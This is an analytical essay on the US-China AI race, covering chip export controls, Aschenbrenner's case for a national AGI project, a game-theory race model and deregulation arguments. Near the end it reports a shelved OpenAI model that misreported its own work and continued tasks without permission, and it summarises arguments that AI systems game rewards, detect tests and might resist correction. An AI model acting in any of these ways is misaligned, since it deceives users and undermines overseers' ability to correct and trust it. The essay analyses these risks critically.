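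The controls have also strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent. Chinese output is growing too, so the shift doesn't only reflect lost American sales. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to make 500,000 of its own. China had already set a goal in 2014 of leading every major part of the chip business by 2030. Chan argues that the American controls made this goal urgent, and that they may therefore speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run even though they slow Chinese AI now.

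Chinese-made chips have started to run popular AI models for users, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. This is progress towards self-reliance, and it weakens the idea that China needs Nvidia to deploy AI widely. Training models on Chinese chips is harder, and Hugging Face finds that developers are only beginning to do it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Export controls may therefore do more to delay China's most advanced models, the race Washington cares about, than to prevent the widespread use of AI that Beijing has made its priority.

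## Why do some argue that America must win an AI race?

The chip controls make most sense to people who think that the most advanced models will soon decide which country can dominate the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest public case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that he published two months after OpenAI fired him. By his own account he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company considered a leak, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

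1. AGI will probably arrive by about 2027.
2. AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence.
3. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence, and perhaps of only months, will give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
4. China will compete, and can catch up by stealing American models and methods.
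5. A comfortable lead would give America time to make superintelligence safe. A narrow one would not.
6. So the American government must secure the laboratories and run a national project to get there first.

### How the argument works

Aschenbrenner gets his date by extending trends. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the compute used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together they multiply what he calls effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. His best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 is a 100,000-fold increase, which would require something like the $100 billion computing cluster he calls plausible. A jump of roughly that size had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to that of a clever high-school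 student in 2023. He thinks another such jump could produce a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher, which is what he means by AGI. He admits the error bars are large, mainly because companies were running out of text to train on.

Millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expects superintelligence by 2030.

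In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent AI researchers could open a similar gap within a few years. He thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones or building thousands of interceptors for each missile.

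Leopold Aschenbrenner thought China could stay in this race because its factories already made adequate chips, it built power stations much faster than America, and it could steal the rest. A finished model is a large file, so whoever copies it gets the result of all the money and work that went into it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he worried even more about the theft of methods. He estimated that the algorithmic secrets American laboratories would soon hold were worth as much as having ten to a hundred times as much compute, and said that thousands of people had access to secrets of this kind.

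The argument is about safety as well as military superiority. Nobody knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and a developer might have to stop for six months at the critical moment to work on that problem. A country with a two-year lead could stop that long and still be ahead, but with only a two-month lead it would probably keep going.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner doubts that a start-up can keep out Chinese intelligence, and he does not want a chief executive to have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects the government to step in by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, while the laboratories merge more or less voluntarily. He presents government intervention mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it the only sane option.

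Under Aschenbrenner's plan, America would pool its resources with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies, much as Roosevelt and Churchill combined their atomic programmes. A wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Once it was clear that America would win, China would get a similar offer, with a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

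If superintelligence lets its owner disarm every rival, China cannot rely on this offer's promise of noninterference and has a reason to act before America builds it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes Chinese planners as having to choose between permanent subordination and an attack on American data centres and chip factories. Aschenbrenner sees this danger too, but thinks China will negotiate because it will know that it can't win. His offer is therefore most credible if superintelligence is less decisive than he says.

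### How his forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner dated many of his predictions, and those about capability and investment have been the most accurate. He expected models to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and in many technical fields they now do. He forecast about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026. Metatrends' *Supersonic Tsunami* reports that five American cloud companies alone plan about $690 billion of capital spending that year, most of it for AI. He also expected a single ten-gigawatt cluster by about 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft alone has contracted for more than ten gigawatts, though not in one cluster. His forecast of AGI by 2027 has a year left, and models do a growing share of AI research but not yet all of it.

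Aschenbrenner was right that China would compete. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. But he expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and for China chips have been the tighter limit, largely because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. He had noted in a footnote that Chinese companies still used Western memory, "which for some reason is not export controlled?" BIS restricted it six months later, so this forecast may have failed partly because the US government did what he wanted.

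Aschenbrenner's most alarming forecast was that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026. No public evidence settles whether they did. Chinese companies have caught up on some methods without any known theft. DeepSeek, for example, published a recipe for training models to reason in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first such model. Companies can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers and needs no access to its internals. RAND, a research organisation that has studied the problem, considers algorithmic insights far harder to contain than the models themselves, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. This evidence supports Aschenbrenner's fear that a lead in algorithms won't last, but weakens his claim that locking down the laboratories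 would preserve it.

Aschenbrenner predicted a national AGI project by 2028. In December 2026, the leading American laboratories were still separate private companies, and officials were still arguing over whether to sell chips to China. His prediction will be hard to disprove, however, because he would count a set of defence contracts as a national project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI is coming and that armies will need it, but denies that the state must therefore take over its development.

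### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a RAND draft. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping the necessary chips from their rivals. The group would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits, backed by the threat of a superior army. Aschenbrenner would leave China's rulers alone if they gave up superintelligence, whereas Amodei wants countries to help promote democracy in return for the benefits. Transformer interprets this as asking authoritarian states to become democracies themselves.

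His version of the argument has a gap because he does not ask the government to take over the laboratories. A national lead allows time for safety work only if the leading company is willing to slow down, and the top American companies are much less than two years apart. A company that stopped for six months might lose to a competitor in the same city. This is partly why Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories to merge.

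America's lead is also shorter than the argument requires. In a later paper, Anthropic argues that closing the gaps in the chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chan estimates a lead of several months or more, which by Aschenbrenner's own reckoning is uncomfortably close to a race in which nobody has time to be careful.

### The tech right's version

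*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that for years people spoke of an AI race without saying whether the prize was world domination or ordinary economic success. The tech right (technology investors and executives allied with the American political right) mostly means something closer to economic success, along with military strength.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a company that sells software to armies, says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley has a duty to help defend the country, an outlook often called "patriotic tech". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that gets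 new technology into its armed forces fastest wins. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full page in the *Washington Post* to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, defined victory by market share, saying that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack".

These arguments don't depend on AGI being near, and some of the people who make them think it isn't. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", though that view has become less plausible since 2025.

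The slogan "America must win" doesn't settle whether to sell advanced chips to China, because the two versions of the race lead to opposite policies. If the race ends at superintelligence in a few years, every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival get there, and it hardly matters whose software Chinese programmers use in 2035. If the race is for customers and has no end, Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers on American chips makes more sense. Sacks and Nvidia take much the same view. They disagree with Amodei mainly about when powerful AI will arrive and how much it will be able to do.

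### Is there a finish line?

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, doubts that either country will win outright. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argues that the competition is splitting into separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, worldwide adoption, and robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, yet the best Chinese models are already almost as good as American ones for routine coding or translation. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" world in which America leads in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper models and puts AI into machines. He thinks selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China makes this outcome more likely.

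Kahl and Jim Mitre had already argued in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that there are at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, takes a similar view and argues that America should build more power stations and revive its manufacturing, or China may do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

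The best reply to Kahl is Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still approaching that point, China's advantage in humanoid robots and drones will no longer look impressive. A superintelligence could presumably design better robots and better factories to build them, so the country that reached superintelligence first would go on to win the other contests. The fact that each country leads in some areas today doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because Kahl describes AI as it is now and Aschenbrenner is writing about what it may be in 2030.

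Aschenbrenner's evidence for a decisive advantage is weak. Better weapon designs are of no use in a war until the weapons are built, and China is the world's largest manufacturer. The Gulf War doesn't show that better technology can defeat a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country with one surviving missile submarine can still destroy several cities, so America would have to find practically all of China's submarines and be sure that it had. Aschenbrenner lists ways a superintelligence might manage this, but he has no evidence that any of them would work. Governments should take the possibility seriously, but his evidence doesn't justify his certainty that "it would simply be no contest".

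### What senators heard

Congress was hearing about China and American values well before Aschenbrenner published. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped passages into themes, and found three recurring ideas: the promise of enormous benefits from AI, the belief that nobody can stop it, and AI nationalism.

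Leach uses "AI nationalism" more broadly than Hogarth, to include the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to balance security against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Leach concludes that this way of talking makes it harder to criticise the industry.

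The study shows that senators and executives talked alike, but not that the senators got the idea from the executives. Leach suggests they did by describing senators as taking up the idea after industry had laid it out, but Coons spoke at the first hearing and Gupta not until the fifth. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, but counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, and the ten he says came from industry would be a majority only of the 16.

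### Who gains from the argument

Many people profit from the idea of a race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. In the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Around the time he published his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he said America must build. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

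Transformer, which has criticised the idea of an AI race, discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and another research centre that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

People who profit from the argument may still be right. Nvidia makes money if America sells chips to China, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors can't get them, so a financial motive can't settle whether to sell. Aschenbrenner's fund is also what we would expect if he believed his own forecasts. A motive matters when people have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check Aschenbrenner's trend lines against public figures, and several have held up. But the officials who met Altman in 2017 had good reason to ask for other evidence, because he was telling them about a secret Chinese programme and wanted billions of dollars to compete with it.

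## Does treating AI as a race make it more dangerous?

A company that fears losing a race may skip precautions it would otherwise take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem. People who want America to race and people who want it to stop can both find support in the model.

### The race model

Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s, using the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

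A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. The second team can let the leader win at safety s, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth about s − d. It has no reason to prefer either when

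s − d = s(1 − e), which gives s = d/e.

This is the safest the leader can be, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

Extra teams make this race more dangerous. When capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67 percent for two teams and 75 percent for three. Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the figure would be 50 percent, because neither could see that the race was close and that it had to drop nearly all its precautions to win. This complicates arms control, which requires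 each side to check on the other, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety and his critics' claim that enmity is dangerous are both correct in this model. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. But one policy can change both. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 55 percent. Such a policy makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. Nobody has measured either on the model's scale, so these percentages are only illustrative.

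The model leaves out a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams would have only a rough idea of each other's capability, might hate some rivals more than others, and would be unsure how safe their precautions made them. The teams in the model can't attack each other, sign a treaty or share safety research, and no government sets rules for them. The model also assumes that every team knows the odds of disaster. A real company that wrongly believes its AI is safe will skip precautions even if it has no rivals, and better relations with China would not change that.

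### Could the story make itself true?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, calls the American story of a race with China for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his argument at length. He says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and he and Kristy Loke make the same case in The Wire China. He fears that Chinese leaders will start to race because Americans keep telling them they are already racing.

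Transformer gives a small example of how this might happen. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares AI competition to the space race, in which each superpower kept trying to outdo the other's last achievement. A project can look worthwhile until one considers how the rival will respond.

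Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that officials have no shared idea of the stakes, since some expect superintelligence and others don't. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the people in charge had disagreed wildly about what the bombs could do.

A good reply to the charge of self-fulfilment is that China needs no encouragement from Washington. If superintelligence would bring the military power that Aschenbrenner expects, Chinese leaders will notice as AI improves, whatever Americans call the competition. Americans have also talked of an AI race since 2017, and by Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account China still isn't racing to AGI, so the talk can't have had much effect so far. American actions have had a clearer effect. Chan found that the chip controls made Beijing's drive for its own chip industry urgent. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is therefore more convincing about the policies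 that accompany the race framing than about the framing itself.

### "China will win" as an argument against rules

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. The argument has since become common. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

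The best-known case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so it isn't clear that the argument about China was decisive. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

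The campaign then moved to Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose to China without it. Transformer reports that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television advertisements about the race that year, and that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan. In the name of beating China, OpenAI wanted, among other things, looser copyright law for AI training data.

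Abiri rejects the three assumptions that he says are needed to justify giving up rules for speed: that the speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies considerably, and that the lead adds more to national security than the lack of rules takes away. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies by letting them know what they will be liable for. And a country without rules makes it easier for its enemies to get help with propaganda or biological weapons.

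Abiri's case against the first assumption is good but incomplete, since a gap in test scores doesn't measure how far ahead a country is in time, and Aschenbrenner's argument only requires America to be ahead when AI starts to improve itself. The second assumption is harder to judge because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation is about environmental rules. Emissions standards apply to foreign car makers as well as domestic ones, but a Chinese laboratory can train a model without obeying Californian law.

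That difference gives opponents of regulation their best argument, which the race model illustrates. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If a law forces only the leader to raise its safety to 0.8, a foreign rival can overtake it with a safety just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent. But if the rival is in the same country, the law binds both of them, so the leader wins at 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

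The leading American AI companies' closest rivals are other American companies, so a national law could relieve much of the competitive pressure on them, provided it delayed them by less than their lead over China. The delay would depend on what the law required. A few weeks of testing would slow them much less than a ban on training, and a warning that China will "take the lead" doesn't account for this difference. China also regulates AI.

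### Who controls the winner?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country racing to superintelligence faces three dangers: it may lose, provoke a war, or win but be unable to control what it has built. The third has no precedent in earlier arms races, because bombs do not have goals.

They explain that developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that resembles what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Training also shows only what a system does, not why. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in a test but very different behaviour in use. Current models can often detect tests, which makes the tests less informative. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so they say a superintelligence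 with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, even if it had no wish to harm people.

Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to humanity's survival or that they pose none.

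Racing would make AI more dangerous in several ways. It would leave less time for safety research and draw money and people away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, so outsiders could not check a laboratory's work. When many groups can each build a dangerous system alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

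Aschenbrenner accepts most of this but argues that a country with a comfortable lead could stop and fix the problem. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the US government would want to. The Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. In the race model, the leader spends its whole lead on safety because it has no other use for the time, whereas a real government could spend it on weapons and a real company on gaining market share.

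### Would a rival strike first?

The second danger is war, since China would have a reason to attack before America could disarm it. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is therefore self-defeating. AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, because governments can't measure the abilities of a model in another country's data centre the way they can count missiles and aircraft. Two countries might therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

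Rendall and colleagues share this fear but give several reasons to doubt that China or America would attack. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is an extraordinary risk to take against something that looks harmless. But if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, its rival would no longer dismiss it as science fiction and might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba. So the danger is probably small now and would be greatest when one side was about to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

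The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, neither country has to strike first, but the winner of the race also would not get the decisive advantage that is supposed to justify racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that a false belief in such an advantage could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

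They do think rivals could cooperate in one way. No country wants another to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains by sharing what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. America could share methods for controlling AI without a treaty, but some of them also make AI more useful, and Washington would be reluctant to share those.

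### Why some people worried about safety support export controls

Some of the people most worried about losing control of AI helped create the chip controls. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces much of the work behind the 2022 rule to a few officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny. He had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which later published the race model. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 percent, and he wants the controls tightened.

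Their position is less odd than it looks, because export controls can widen America's lead without removing any of its safety rules. Unlike subsidies or deregulation, they slow one competitor without directly speeding up the others. They may also reduce the number of teams near the front, which lowers the risk in most versions of the race model.

Chips are also much easier to control than ideas. A government can count them and trace where they go, so an agreement to limit AI would probably have to rely on controlling chips. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose the race, say countries could agree on limits on compute, as well as safety standards and ways to verify them. Someone who hopes for a treaty may therefore want governments to start learning how to track chips now.

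Chip export controls create enmity. The Wire China mentions American experts who think the controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. The United States has also put a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its list of restricted organisations, and the international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out. That exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, because refusing to discuss safety with a rival's scientists makes its AI more dangerous without slowing it down, as withholding chips does.

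### A shelved model and two summits

Competition does not always override caution. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it had also become more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

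OpenAI's decision to stop the release is good evidence that a leading company can put safety before a launch date, but weaker evidence that it would do so when much more was at stake. The race model is about precautions that make a company lose its place in the race. This one delayed OpenAI by some weeks, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by mid-November. OpenAI did not stop its research, and said it would work on the safety of future models that it expects to be more capable. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would have noticed that the assistant lied about its work.

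The American and Chinese governments have also been talking. In May, Transformer reported that they were considering official discussions about AI and named Scott Bessent as the likely American lead. He had recently written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. In September, after a summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel is useful even to enemies, because it lets one side explain that a runaway system was an accident and not an attack.

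Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

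The omission matters because Biden and Xi did publish a narrower commitment in November 2024, that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, including drones and targeting systems that both armies are building. Because the promise is unwritten, each government can decide later what "involved" means. The two countries still talk about accidents and weapons despite their rivalry, but nothing they have announced would slow the development of more capable models or require anyone to show that a model is safe before training a stronger one.
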